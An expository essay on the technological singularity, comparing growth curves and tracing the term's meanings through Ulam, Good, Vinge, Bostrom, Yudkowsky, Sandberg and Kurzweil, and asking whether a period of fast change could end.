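# What the technological singularity has meant, and whether such a period would have an end

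## Growth curves, and how a mathematical word came to be used of technology

"Technological singularity" is a name for several related claims about runaway technological change. The best-known claim, about computing, is that once machines can design machines, each generation will speed up the development of the next, leading to a burst of very fast change. Such a burst, if it comes, may or may not end. The name makes that question harder than it looks, because a singularity in mathematics is a point, which has no length.

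Whether a burst of growth can end depends a good deal on the shape of the growth. People often call anything fast "exponential", which hides a difference in shape that matters for every argument about how long the burst could last.

### Four curves

A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount every year. It grows exponentially if it gains the same percentage every year, so the time it takes to double, called its doubling time, stays constant. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks in proportion to the time left before some fixed date T. The simplest formula for this is x(t) = C/(T − t), where C is a constant. Logistic growth follows an S-shaped curve, starting out exponentially, then slowing and levelling off at a ceiling.

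All four curves in the table start at 1. The exponential doubles every year, the hyperbola has C = 10 and T = 10, and the logistic curve nearly doubles each year at first but has a ceiling of 100.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 2 | 24 |
| 9 | 10 | 512 | 10 | 84 |
| 9.9 | 10.9 | 955 | 100 | 91 |
| 9.99 | 10.99 | 1,017 | 1,000 | 91 |
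| 9.999 | 10.999 | 1,023 | 10,000 | 91 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | no value | 91 |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 | (−1) | 100 |

The hyperbola stays below the exponential until less than four days before year 10, and from then on nothing else in the table comes near it. Its first doubling takes 5 years, the next 2.5 and the next 1.25, each taking half of the time that remains before year 10. The sum 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … comes to 10, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year 10. The exponential takes a full year for every doubling, so infinitely many doublings would take infinitely many years. Even an exponential that doubled every second would have a finite value on every date.

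The hyperbolic curve goes to infinity as time approaches T. At T, the formula involves dividing by zero and gives no value. After T, it gives negative numbers, which are meaningless for a population or a stock of computers.

Three of the curves follow the same equation for the speed of growth, dx/dt = g·x^p, where g is a constant. Growth is linear when p = 0 and exponential when p = 1, and p = 2 gives the hyperbola in the table. The philosopher and futures researcher Anders Sandberg reviewed growth laws of this kind in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. He reports that any exponent above 1 gives a finite-time singularity, meaning a definite date at which the formula goes to infinity. If x starts at 1 and g is 10 per cent a year, that date arrives after 1/(g(p − 1)) years, which is 10 years for p = 2, 100 years for p = 1.1 and 1,000 years for p = 1.01.

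So the line between the two kinds of growth is mathematically exact, but it can be very hard to find in data. After a century, the curve with p = 1.01 reaches about 38,000 and the plain exponential about 22,000. An exponential growing by 10.5 per cent a year instead of 10 would produce much the same gap.

The logistic curve follows a different equation, dx/dt = r(K − x)x, where K is the ceiling and r controls how fast x grows. While x is small compared with K, the bracket hardly changes and growth is close to exponential. As x nears K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth slows towards zero too. Data from only the early part of the curve are therefore hard to distinguish from an exponential.

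### What mathematicians and physicists mean by a singularity

To a mathematician, a singularity is a point at which a function has no value or stops behaving smoothly. The function 1/x has one at zero, and so does the absolute value of x, whose graph has a sharp corner there but stays finite. The hyperbola's singularity at T is a fairly well-behaved type called a pole. An *essential* singularity is less regular. For example, e^(1/x) grows without limit as x approaches zero from the right but approaches zero as x does so from the left, and its behaviour is more complicated still among the complex numbers. Whatever its type, an isolated singularity is a single point, so one that occurs at a moment in time has no duration.

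Physicists meet singularities when a theory gives an infinite value for something they could in principle measure. In Newton's theory, the attraction between two point masses grows without limit as the distance between them goes to zero. Einstein's theory of gravity gives infinite curvature at the centre of a black hole, and infinite density if one traces the expansion of the universe back far enough. Physicists usually take such an infinity as a sign that they have applied the theory outside the range in which it works, rather than as something that exists in nature. Real bodies, for instance, have a size and collide before the distance between their centres reaches zero.

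Sandberg wants growth models read in the same way. The economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, whose work he discusses, disagree. They hold that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible and reject any law of knowledge growth that leads there. They also reject exponents below 1, because these imply that knowledge started from zero at a finite date in the past, which leaves only the plain exponential. Sandberg replies that nobody has to believe an abstract model holds for all time. A law with a singularity may fit the present well and fail later, when something it leaves out begins to matter.

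Sandberg's view seems the stronger one. Several researchers fitted C/(T − t) to the world's population and claimed a good match, but the population has not followed the curve since about 1970. The formula goes to infinity at T, which did not spoil the fit to earlier centuries but guaranteed that it would eventually fail. The date T still has a modest use, because if growth really is hyperbolic, it must turn into something else by then. The formula does not show whether that would be a halt, a collapse or a slower kind of growth.

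### Moore's law

People who argued about computers had exponential growth in mind. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year, and in 1975 he changed the figure to every two years. Others extended the name "Moore's law" to the speed of computers and the computing power that a dollar buys, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil went further with his "law of accelerating returns". Moore's law is a regularity observed in one industry rather than a law of nature. A quantity that doubles every two years grows about a thousandfold in twenty years and about a millionfold in forty.

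Early forecasters who relied on the growth of computing power estimated how much computing a human brain does, counted the doublings still needed to match it, and calculated a date. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge based his forecast of superhuman intelligence largely on this trend, as Vinge (1993) says in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. Estimates of the remaining gap varied widely. Vinge reports that at a workshop in 1992, a minority of the participants put the largest computers of the day within three orders of magnitude of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people supposed, in which case the gap might be as wide as ten orders of magnitude. At one doubling every two years, the smaller gap takes about 20 years to close and the larger about 66. Vinge thought that if the larger figure was right, hardware growth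 might well level off before closing the gap.

Moore's law does not by itself imply a singularity. In a model that Sandberg summarises, the roboticist Hans Moravec derives the law by assuming that a fixed number of unaided engineers add to knowledge at a steady rate and that computer speed rises exponentially with knowledge. Computer speed then grows exponentially over time but is finite on every date.

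### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word was already being used of technology before Moore drew his line. After the leading mathematician and computer pioneer John von Neumann died in February 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote a memoir of him, which the American Mathematical Society published in 1958. In a draft sent to Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it was making in how people live. He wrote that this acceleration seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life as we know it could not continue.

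People have since based a great deal on that single sentence, which gives no formula or date and does not mention thinking machines. In the sentence before it, Ulam reports von Neumann's worry that civilisation might come to value science less and that quite different things might occupy people's minds, so the "human affairs" that could not continue may have been intellectual ones as much as any other. Ulam was paraphrasing, so "singularity" may have been his word or von Neumann's. Both men knew what an essential singularity is in mathematics, and in that sense the phrase would describe something worse behaved than a hyperbola. Ulam more probably meant "essential" in its everyday sense, but one sentence is too little evidence to settle it.

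The thinking machines came in with the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked on code-breaking with Alan Turing during the war. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued as follows:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
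3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could do the same in their turn. There would be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

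Good also answered some objections. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, because it is easier to make human brains by having children. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the money. He gave no calculation for that figure. Another objection came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. Good answered that the machine could improve itself bit by bit instead.

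The argument depends less on Moore's law than one might expect. Good thought that computers would probably run about a million times faster than neurons in pulses per second, but that this speed would probably not be enough. He expected the machine to also need a vast number of parts working in parallel, as the brain has, and most likely a very large artificial neural network.

The weak step in Good's argument is the one from a single better machine to an explosion. By definition, the first ultraintelligent machine designs better than the people who built it, so it is reasonable to expect that it could produce something better than itself. The definition leaves open how much better, and how soon. If each generation adds half the improvement that the previous one added, the gains go 1, ½, ¼ and so on, their sum never passes 2, and the process levels off much as the top of a logistic curve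 does. Equal gains at equal intervals would make a straight line, and equal percentage gains at equal intervals would make an exponential. A finite-time singularity requires the intervals to keep shrinking fast enough for their sum to stay finite, while the gains do not die away. Good gave no rates, so his argument is compatible with all four curves in the table. His word "explosion" fits this range of outcomes fairly well, since an explosion ends when its fuel runs out.

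Vinge applied the word to machine intelligence. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* traces the term in print to a short piece he wrote for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, and quotes his later recollection that he had first used it on a panel in 1982. In the *Omni* piece he compared the moment when people create intelligences greater than their own to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He used the physicist's singularity as an image of something one cannot see past. In 2001 Vinge thought that von Neumann's notion differed somewhat from his own, because von Neumann had been thinking of technological progress as such, whereas for Vinge the essential thing was the creation of something smarter than a human being.

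Vinge's 1993 essay calls the singularity "a point where our old models must be discarded". Physicists read an infinity in much the same way, as a sign that a theory of gravity has failed, but the models Vinge means are everyone's expectations about the future. The essay is less precise about growth. It describes the change as an "exponential runaway", although an exponential never reaches infinity in finite time. But Vinge also expects ever more intelligent entities to appear at ever shorter intervals, which would produce hyperbolic growth. He was not choosing between the curves, and Sandberg thinks that few people, if any, believe in literally infinite progress. Sandberg complains that the word "singularity" has nonetheless led critics to assume a mathematical infinity and dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

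### A start, an end and a clock

A point has no length, so a question about length has to be about a stretch of time around it. We can call that stretch the *fast period*, the time during which change is much faster than before or after. Such a period is bounded in duration if it has an identifiable start and end, and a stated clock on which to measure the time between them.

The start of the period might be an event, such as the first machine that meets Good's definition, or the moment when some doubling time drops below a stated figure. The end might be the moment when the doubling time climbs back above that figure. The period can end without anything returning to its old level. The logistic curve, for example, finishes at a hundred times its starting value. The length of the period depends on the start and end points chosen, so a stated length means little without them. The logistic curve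 in the table takes 6.3 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its ceiling, and 8.5 years to go from 5 to 95 per cent.

The other curves are less useful for marking when a burst of change starts and ends. A straight line has no burst. An exponential has the same doubling time in every year, so any start or end has to come from outside the curve. The hyperbola does offer a start, at year 8, when its doubling time falls below a year. The formula can hold for at most two more years, but fast change might well continue after that in some other shape.

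The choice of clock matters because some of those living through the period might think much faster than people do. Vinge imagined a mind that runs a million times faster than its keepers. Such a mind would do a year of thinking in about 32 seconds, so a period that lasted a month on the calendar would contain more than eighty thousand years of its thinking.

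## What different writers mean by a singularity, and which meanings allow it to end

People who argue about how long a singularity would last often have different things in mind, and some of these things cannot last at all. To get a more critical discussion of Vinge's idea, the economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, invited 34 people to comment on it. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. One of the thirteen was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who observed that writers were using the word for at least three things:

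- *Verticality*: technological development becomes extremely fast.
- *Superintelligence*: someone creates an artificial mind that is more intelligent than any human being.
- *Unpredictability*: nobody can know beforehand what the world will be like afterwards. This is stronger than saying that we happen to know little about it.

Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether all three were part of his definition. Suppose machines overtake people and technology advances rapidly, but a few forecasters correctly describe the world that results. We could then say either that there was no singularity, or that there was one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this choice purely verbal, but worth making so that people do not talk past one another. The choice matters more when we ask how long a singularity would last, because the three things can end at different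 times. Technological development might slow after five years, while the superintelligent machines might still be running a thousand years later.

Vinge replied that verticality was only a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence. In the same discussion, he reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result if technical progress continues for some years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Neither claim is about speed, so a singularity in this sense could happen without a burst of fast change.

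Vinge sometimes included speed in his account of the singularity. Stewart Brand, in *Vernor Vinge*, summarises a talk in which Vinge described a "Singularity event". Self-accelerating technologies, driven by artificial intelligence, would cause a transformation so deep that nobody could know what lay on the other side. All three of Bostrom's meanings are in that description. In 1993 Vinge called the singularity a point, but in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge 2005) he called it a transition, which can take time.

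### Three schools and their strong claims

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on artificial intelligence and an advocate of the intelligence explosion, divided thinking about the singularity into three schools, each with a core claim and a more ambitious strong claim.

**Accelerating change** is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that change speeds up because technology helps create more technology, while people expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lives. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, which allow fairly precise forecasts of when a given technology will arrive.

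**The event horizon** is Vinge's school. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all technological progress so far, so once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ in kind from the past. Its strong claim is that the future after the creation of a superhuman mind is absolutely unpredictable, because nobody could foresee what such a mind would do without being at least as intelligent. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves could be predicted only by someone who played chess at its level.

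**The intelligence explosion** is the school of Good and Yudkowsky. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that increases intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like fissions in a nuclear chain reaction. Progress would then run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons and reach superintelligence before hitting physical limits.

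Yudkowsky thinks that the core claims support each other but that the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecast for 2099 that extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, because it requires guessing what minds smarter than ours will do. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, under which progress would by then have outpaced Moore's law. The event-horizon and explosion claims are hard to combine too, because saying that the machines will keep improving until they approach physical limits is a prediction about the world after their creation.

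The strong claims also differ in what they imply about an end. A smooth exponential has no end. If the future is absolutely unpredictable, the fast period may end, but nobody could say so in advance. Only the strong explosion claim includes something that would stop the process, physical limits, and Yudkowsky gives no date or duration for them.

### What kind of thing each meaning names

Sandberg found nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature. Four are about growth: accelerating change, technology that speeds up its own development, the intelligence explosion, and infinite progress within a finite time. Two are about the emergence of something new, either a superintelligence or a new form of organisation, which he calls a phase transition. In another two, acceleration gives way to slower growth (an inflexion point) or to a crisis in a world that has become too interconnected to stay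 stable (a "complexity disaster"). The ninth is the prediction horizon.

Sandberg credits Bostrom with first noticing the three largest groups of meanings: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. He adds that any of these might be confined to one machine or a small group, or might involve the whole economy. They could also happen on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human life or history, so the word "singularity" does not by itself imply a short period.

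Some writers have stopped using the word "singularity". Bostrom, in the opening chapter of *Superintelligence*, sets aside the "miscellaneous notions" that people attach to it. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) did not want to defend some of the claims that readers associated with the word, so they defended three separate claims about human-level AI and the intelligence explosion instead.

Sandberg also noticed that writers disagree over whether what matters is a point or event, the whole process, or a long historical trend. The choice greatly affects how long a singularity could last. A point on a curve is an instant. An event, such as the completion of a machine, lasts only as long as it takes to happen. A quantity may cross a threshold in an instant but can stay above it for years. A period always has a duration, even if it never ends. A fact about an observer, such as being unable to forecast,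 is true of particular people at particular times.

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, Kurzweil defines the singularity as "a future period during which the pace of technological change will be so rapid", and its impact so deep, that it will irreversibly transform human life. The period starts roughly when change becomes rapid enough to have that effect, but the definition gives no end. Kurzweil also says that the power of technology is growing exponentially. Exponential growth adds more each year, so once the pace is fast enough to count as "so rapid", it stays fast enough. The period would therefore end only if growth later slowed, which the definition does not require. According to LessWrong, a discussion site, Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045, which could be the year the period starts but does not indicate how long it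 would last.

Transpolitica, a futurist publisher, defines the singularity as an unprecedented break in human history, set off by AIs that are more intelligent than people in every respect, with outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee. Under this definition, the change takes "at most, perhaps a decade" once it begins, so a machine takeover that took thirty years would not be a singularity. The definition includes no test for when the change is complete, so it is unclear when the decade would end.

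Transpolitica also describes a much more modest usage at Singularity University, which runs courses on fast-improving technologies. There the word means little more than the disruption that follows when a new technology overtakes an old one, as digital photography overtook film. A singularity of this kind can end quietly, when most users have switched.

If the singularity is defined as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless, whether one occurs depends on the observer and the time. Bostrom (1997) raised this objection in a mailing-list message headed "Re: Black Goo", replying to someone who had used that definition. He argued that if he found a way to predict something meaningful about the future of intelligence, no singularity would occur for him, even in the middle of immense acceleration. He proposed calling the limit of prediction "the horizon" and keeping "singularity" for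 the acceleration itself.

A horizon can still have a duration if we specify whose horizon it is. Two people might live through the same events, one unable to forecast anything useful for twenty years and the other for two, and both could be right about how long the period lasted. Transpolitica cites an 1873 essay by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell that contains a related idea. Maxwell wrote of "singular points" at which an influence too small to notice decides a large result, as when frost loosens a rock balanced on a mountainside. Nobody can predict which valley the rock will fall into while that is still undecided, but its course is much easier to foresee once it is rolling, so this kind of unpredictability can end quickly.

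| Meaning | What it names | Does "how long does it last?" make sense? | What would count as the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite progress | A point on a curve | No | Nothing, since the formula gives no value there |
| Inflexion point | A point on a curve | Only for a stretch around the point | Growth falls below a chosen fraction of its top speed |
| Creation of superintelligence | An event | Only for the work of creating it | The first such machine is running |
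| Complexity disaster | An event | Yes, for the crisis | The world settles into a different pattern of change |
| Verticality | A threshold of speed | Yes, for the time spent above it | Development slows to below the threshold |
| Phase transition | A threshold between two forms of organisation | Yes for the changeover, but not necessarily for the result | The new organisation is in place |
| Accelerating change or self-improving technology | A period | Yes | Growth stops speeding up |
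| Intelligence explosion | A period | Yes | Machines no longer make much better successors |
| Kurzweil's singularity | A period | Yes | None stated; the pace of change would have to fall |
| Prediction horizon | A fact about an observer | Yes, for a named observer | That observer can forecast usefully again |

"Singularity" can also refer to different stages of one fast period. Writers who mean the creation of superintelligence usually put the singularity at or near the beginning of that period. The inflexion point is in the middle, and a complexity disaster, the crisis in which the acceleration breaks down, is at the end. Sandberg quotes work by the physicist Didier Sornette, which holds that a singularity in a growth formula should "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Three people could agree on the whole course of events and still date the singularity decades apart.

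### The inflexion point

An old FAQ from the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, defined the singularity as "the time when technological development will be at its fastest", according to Yudkowsky. This definition places the singularity just before development starts to slow. A logistic curve grows fastest at half its ceiling. The logistic curve tabulated earlier, with a ceiling of 100, reaches that point after about 6.6 years, when it is growing by about 17 units a year.

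The inflexion point is a single moment, but growth is fast for some time around it. The curve grows at half its top speed or more for 5.1 years, from about year 4.1 to year 9.2. If a tenth of the top speed counts as fast, the period lasts 10.5 years. Whichever fraction one picks, the period has a beginning and an end. The period also depends on measuring speed in units added per year. The curve's doubling time is shortest at the start and lengthens throughout, so someone who measures speed by doubling time would say that the fast period was already fading by the inflexion point.

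Yudkowsky dislikes the definition. He asks what makes this moment interesting, other than that someone has defined it, and what would follow if it came. He thinks a school of thought needs an argument with premises and a conclusion. His complaint is fair. The inflexion-point meaning guarantees an end only by definition, so it is no evidence that real technology will slow down. If technology never slowed, there would be no singularity in this sense.

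Sandberg suggests that the universe may contain only a finite number of useful facts, with new ones becoming harder to find as more become known. Knowledge could then follow a logistic curve, and the singularity would be the historically very brief transition from a pre-technological state to a maximally advanced one. He also calls this the inflexion point, although even a brief transition takes time. Its length would depend on the growth rate and the limit of what can be known, and he gives no figure for either. He notes that other kinds of value might keep growing after knowledge had levelled off, so the end of this kind of singularity would not have to be the end of all growth.

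### Permanent change and a short transition

The phase-transition meaning of singularity includes both a changeover, which can be short, and the new state that follows, which may never end. Water, for example, may take an hour to freeze and then stay frozen for months.

Sandberg's fullest example is the *metasystem transition*, an idea from the cyberneticist Valentin Turchin, in which separate systems join to form a larger one with a new level of control above them. Single cells formed multicellular organisms this way, and individual animals formed societies. At first the new level mainly coordinates the parts. The parts then specialise, the control becomes more effective, and the parts often come to depend on the whole. On this view, some or all of humanity might become parts of a larger organism. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen expects a global one to form relatively soon.

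Such changes are permanent in roughly the sense that a cell from an animal's body cannot easily go back to living alone. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the singularity hypothesis, describes the singularity as a basic break in history, after which people's fate depends mainly on their dealings with AI systems. That dependence could begin within a few years and continue for as long as there are people. Kurzweil's period also has a permanent part, since the transformation of human life is supposed to be irreversible. Two people might therefore agree about what will happen, even though one says the singularity will be over in a decade and the other says it will never end.

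The length of the changeover is harder to determine than the comparison with ice suggests. Sandberg considers the metasystem transition a largely qualitative model and says the transition is undefined without a detailed account of how the parts behave. The biological cases offer analogies, but they don't provide a duration that applies to human society. The parts may also keep specialising long after the new organisation has formed, so dating the end would require choosing a test, such as when most of the parts could no longer survive on their own.

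### Two test cases

Sandberg describes a model, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, in which superintelligence arrives without any faster growth. He calls it a "linear takeover". Human intelligence stays constant, while machine intelligence starts far below it and rises in a straight line. If nearly everyone scores between 90 and 110 on some scale, and the best machine starts at zero and gains one point a year, it enters the human range after 90 years and leaves it after 110. People notice differences near their own level much more than differences far below it, so the machine seems hopeless for most of a century and then appears to leap ahead, although it has never sped up. Sandberg quotes Vinge's remark that computers will probably be as smart as humans, "but only briefly".

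This world has a singularity in the superintelligence sense, and it comes in year 110. Vinge's two claims of 1998 would also hold if the machine's work was harder to understand than earlier advances. There may be a phase transition too, if the machines take over from people. But the pace of change is ordinary, so there is no verticality, accelerating change, intelligence explosion, inflexion point or Kurzweil singularity. This world probably wouldn't qualify even under Transpolitica's definition, because the machine takes twenty years to pass through the human range. Those twenty years have a start and an end, but change is no faster during them than before or after, so it would be a mistake to ask how long the burst of fast change lasted.

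If an economy's growth rose from 3 per cent a year to 30 per cent for a decade, with people in control throughout, and then returned to 3 per cent, the economy would double about every 2.6 years during that decade and end it nearly fourteen times as large. At the old rate, the same growth would have taken 89 years.

A decade of 30 per cent growth, as described here, involves no superintelligence, requires no intelligence explosion and doesn't prevent people from forecasting. Whether it has verticality depends on whether 30 per cent counts as extremely fast, and Bostrom gave no figure. In 1998 he discussed a somewhat similar case, a world with molecular nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) but no superintelligence. He expected very fast progress by the standards of the day, but no singularity, because people would still take years to design complicated machines. He might not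 have called a decade at 30 per cent a singularity either. It would fit Kurzweil's definition better if growth on that scale changed human life permanently.

Even if output is taken as a stand-in for technology, whether this was "the time when technological development will be at its fastest" depends on the measure. Percentage growth was at its highest, but the output added per year was not, because after about seventy more years at 3 per cent the much larger economy would be adding more each year than it did at the height of the boom. The length of the fast period is easier to settle if it means the years in which the economy grows by more than 10 per cent. By that definition it lasted exactly ten years, and people could agree on that while still disagreeing about whether it had been a singularity.

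## Accelerating change, and the objection that a smooth curve has no special point

Kurzweil's version of the singularity depends more than any other on the shape of a curve. He argues that technology speeds up its own development in a regular way. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he presents this as a law of evolution in general, with technology as the continuation of biology.

### The law and its equations

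The law has five premises:

1. Evolution feeds on its own results. Each stage produces better methods, which help to create the next stage. Engineers drew the first computers on paper, for example, and now use computers to design new ones.
2. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on improving it, so the rate of growth itself grows.
3. Any particular method follows an S-curve and levels off as it approaches its limit.
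4. When one method runs out, another takes over and starts a new S-curve. Joined end to end, the S-curves make up one continuing exponential.
5. The resources behind the growth are "relatively unbounded". By resources, Kurzweil means the growing order of the process itself and the variety of its surroundings.

Computing is his main example. He counts the integrated circuit as the fifth method of computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. By his figures, the computing speed that a dollar buys doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by 2001.

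The law depends heavily on a new method always being ready when the old one reaches its limit. Kurzweil notes in *celebrating* (2020), an anniversary collection of his essays, that transistors already had a niche in portable radios when engineers found that they could shrink vacuum tubes no further. But four successful changes of method in one industry are weak evidence for a law. He also accepts one real limit, the amount of computing that matter and energy can support, and expects it to become an issue "within a couple of centuries". So by his own account the acceleration ends, though long after the transformation he predicts.

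The equations use V for the computing power that a dollar buys and W for the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V. Therefore dW/dt = aW, where a is a constant, and both quantities grow exponentially. This doesn't explain why the doubling time has been shrinking, so he adds spending on computers, N, which grows at its own exponential rate k. If N starts at 1, the equation becomes dW/dt = a·e^(kt)·W, with the solution

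W(t) = W(0) · exp[(a/k)(e^(kt) − 1)].

This is a *double exponential*, one exponential inside another. Kurzweil's printed solution instead simplifies to the form exp(Ct²), which grows more slowly. His error doesn't matter here, because both formulas give a finite value on every date.

He also fits a true double exponential to the record of twentieth-century machines. The formula gives a doubling time of 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950, 1.2 years in 2000 and about four months in 2100. This doubling time halves every 57 years and never reaches zero, whereas a hyperbola's halves with every doubling. Kurzweil's curves do not shoot off towards infinity, and he says himself that the growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains the word "singularity" by a function that does shoot off towards infinity, but then describes his trend as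 exponential.

Readers can easily mistake a rate that doubles every decade for one that becomes infinite at a finite date. In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) says that the rate at which people replace their basic technical methods doubles every decade. He says that the world will make twenty years of progress, at the rate of the year 2000, in fourteen years, and then the same again in seven. Bess, in *Appendix L*, continues the series literally and finds that the reasoning "quickly veers into the absurd". If the intervals went on halving, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would be infinite in 2028. But if the rate doubles every decade, the intervals for each twenty years of progress are about 12.6, 6.6, 4.5, 3.4 and 2.8 years. These shrink too slowly for their sum to stay finite, so progress never becomes infinite.

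Sandberg notices that the premises have spending grow because the technology has improved, while the equations have it grow at a fixed rate whatever happens to the technology. If N were proportional to W, the equation would become dW/dt = aW², which is the hyperbola, and there would be a finite-time singularity. In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil said that growth this fast is hard to justify in theory. He argued that a network's value to each user rises only with the logarithm of the number of users, n, so the total value grows as n log n, and growth of this kind produces a double exponential. He also chose the double exponential partly because he thought infinite information unlikely enough to rule out anything faster, at least tentatively.

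### One curve on two graphs

If the curve never goes to infinity, the singularity has to be identified some other way. Kurzweil describes the singularity as the "nearly vertical phase" of exponential growth. In the 2005 book, he also says that technology is beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", the stage when an exponential trend becomes noticeable.

In 2006 the technology writer Kevin Kelly objected, in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, that every exponential looks nearly vertical at the right-hand edge of its graph, wherever that edge is. We can check this with the exponential tabulated earlier, which starts at 1 and doubles every year. Suppose we draw two graphs of it, one ending at year 10 and the other at year 20, each 100 millimetres tall at its right-hand edge.

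| Year | Height on the graph that stops at year 10 | Height on the graph that stops at year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 mm | 0.003 mm |
| 7 | 12.5 mm | 0.01 mm |
| 9 | 50 mm | 0.05 mm |
| 10 | 100 mm | 0.1 mm |
| 15 | – | 3 mm |
| 17 | – | 12.5 mm |
| 19 | – | 50 mm |
| 20 | – | 100 mm |

The curve seems to bend upwards at about year 7 on one graph and about year 17 on the other. By year 10 it has risen steeply on the first graph, but on the second its height at that point is about the thickness of the paper. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same height, the curve is a straight line with no bend. The bend depends on how the graph is drawn, so it can't show when the fast period starts, and nothing else about the curve marks a start or an end.

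Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* (CITP Blog) that exponential growth is common and needn't be dramatic. A bank account that pays 1 per cent a year grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double. Felten knows of no theoretical reason to expect a literal singularity in machine intelligence.

Kelly accepts that there are great transitions, such as language and writing, but thinks that people inside one experience it as smooth and recognise it only afterwards. If so, historians might one day date the start of a fast period that nobody noticed at the time. They would have to date it by what had changed in the world, because a smooth curve has no special point to mark the start.

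Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, concedes much of this. He agrees that an exponential looks the same everywhere and that the singularity "is not a discrete event". But he says growth becomes explosive once it reaches "transformative levels". When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Growth from 10 million nodes to 80 million has the same shape on a logarithmic graph but affected far more of the world.

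This is a good reply to Kelly, but it means that the curve alone doesn't identify the singularity. Eighty million nodes are transformative because of how they compare with the number of people in the world, which isn't on the graph. Kurzweil could also have conceded less. A plain exponential looks the same everywhere because its doubling time never changes, but the doubling time of a double exponential is different on every date, so its points are not all alike. It still has no natural knee, because its growth rate follows a plain exponential, to which Kelly's objection applies.

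### Charts of milestones

Kurzweil also offers evidence from the whole history of life. His chart "Countdown to Singularity" plots the time from each major event to the next against how long ago the event happened, with both axes on logarithmic scales. The points lie near a straight line, and the intervals fall from two billion years between the origin of life and the first cells to fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

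Such a line is easy to misread. Suppose that events happened 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before some final date, so that each wait is nine-tenths of the time left. They form a straight line on these axes, and infinitely many more would fit before the final date. This is the hyperbolic pattern, and it reaches infinity on whatever date the person drawing the chart counts back from. Kelly says that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended Kurzweil's line to the present, the singularity fell in the present too.

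Kurzweil calls Drum's extension "utterly invalid", because one cannot extend a line along a logarithmic time axis in this way. He says the charts show only that change has accelerated. He is right about the extension, but then the charts cannot date a singularity either. Moving the final date by a century changes the age of an event 10,000 years ago by only 1 per cent, so the distant past hardly helps, and any information in the charts about the timing of a singularity has to come from the last few points.

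To show that the acceleration did not depend on his own choice of events, Kurzweil combined fifteen lists of milestones from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and Carl Sagan. Much of this material came from *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, by the physicist Theodore Modis (2002). According to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, Modis had collected thirteen lists, twelve from other sources and one of his own. He merged the events into 28 clusters, the "canonical milestones", and assumed that they were equally important and that each added complexity in inverse proportion to the time until the next. Kurzweil re-plotted the same data and concluded that the rate of technical change was doubling every decade.

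Modis then criticised Kurzweil's method and the assumption of accelerating growth, and questioned the independence of the data, in what Sandberg calls a "spirited response". The worry about independence is serious, because agreement between fifteen lists is strong evidence only if the compilers worked separately, and two of Kurzweil's fifteen are by Modis. Kurzweil says that merging the lists removes noise, meaning disagreements about dates, but merging does not remove a bias that all the compilers share.

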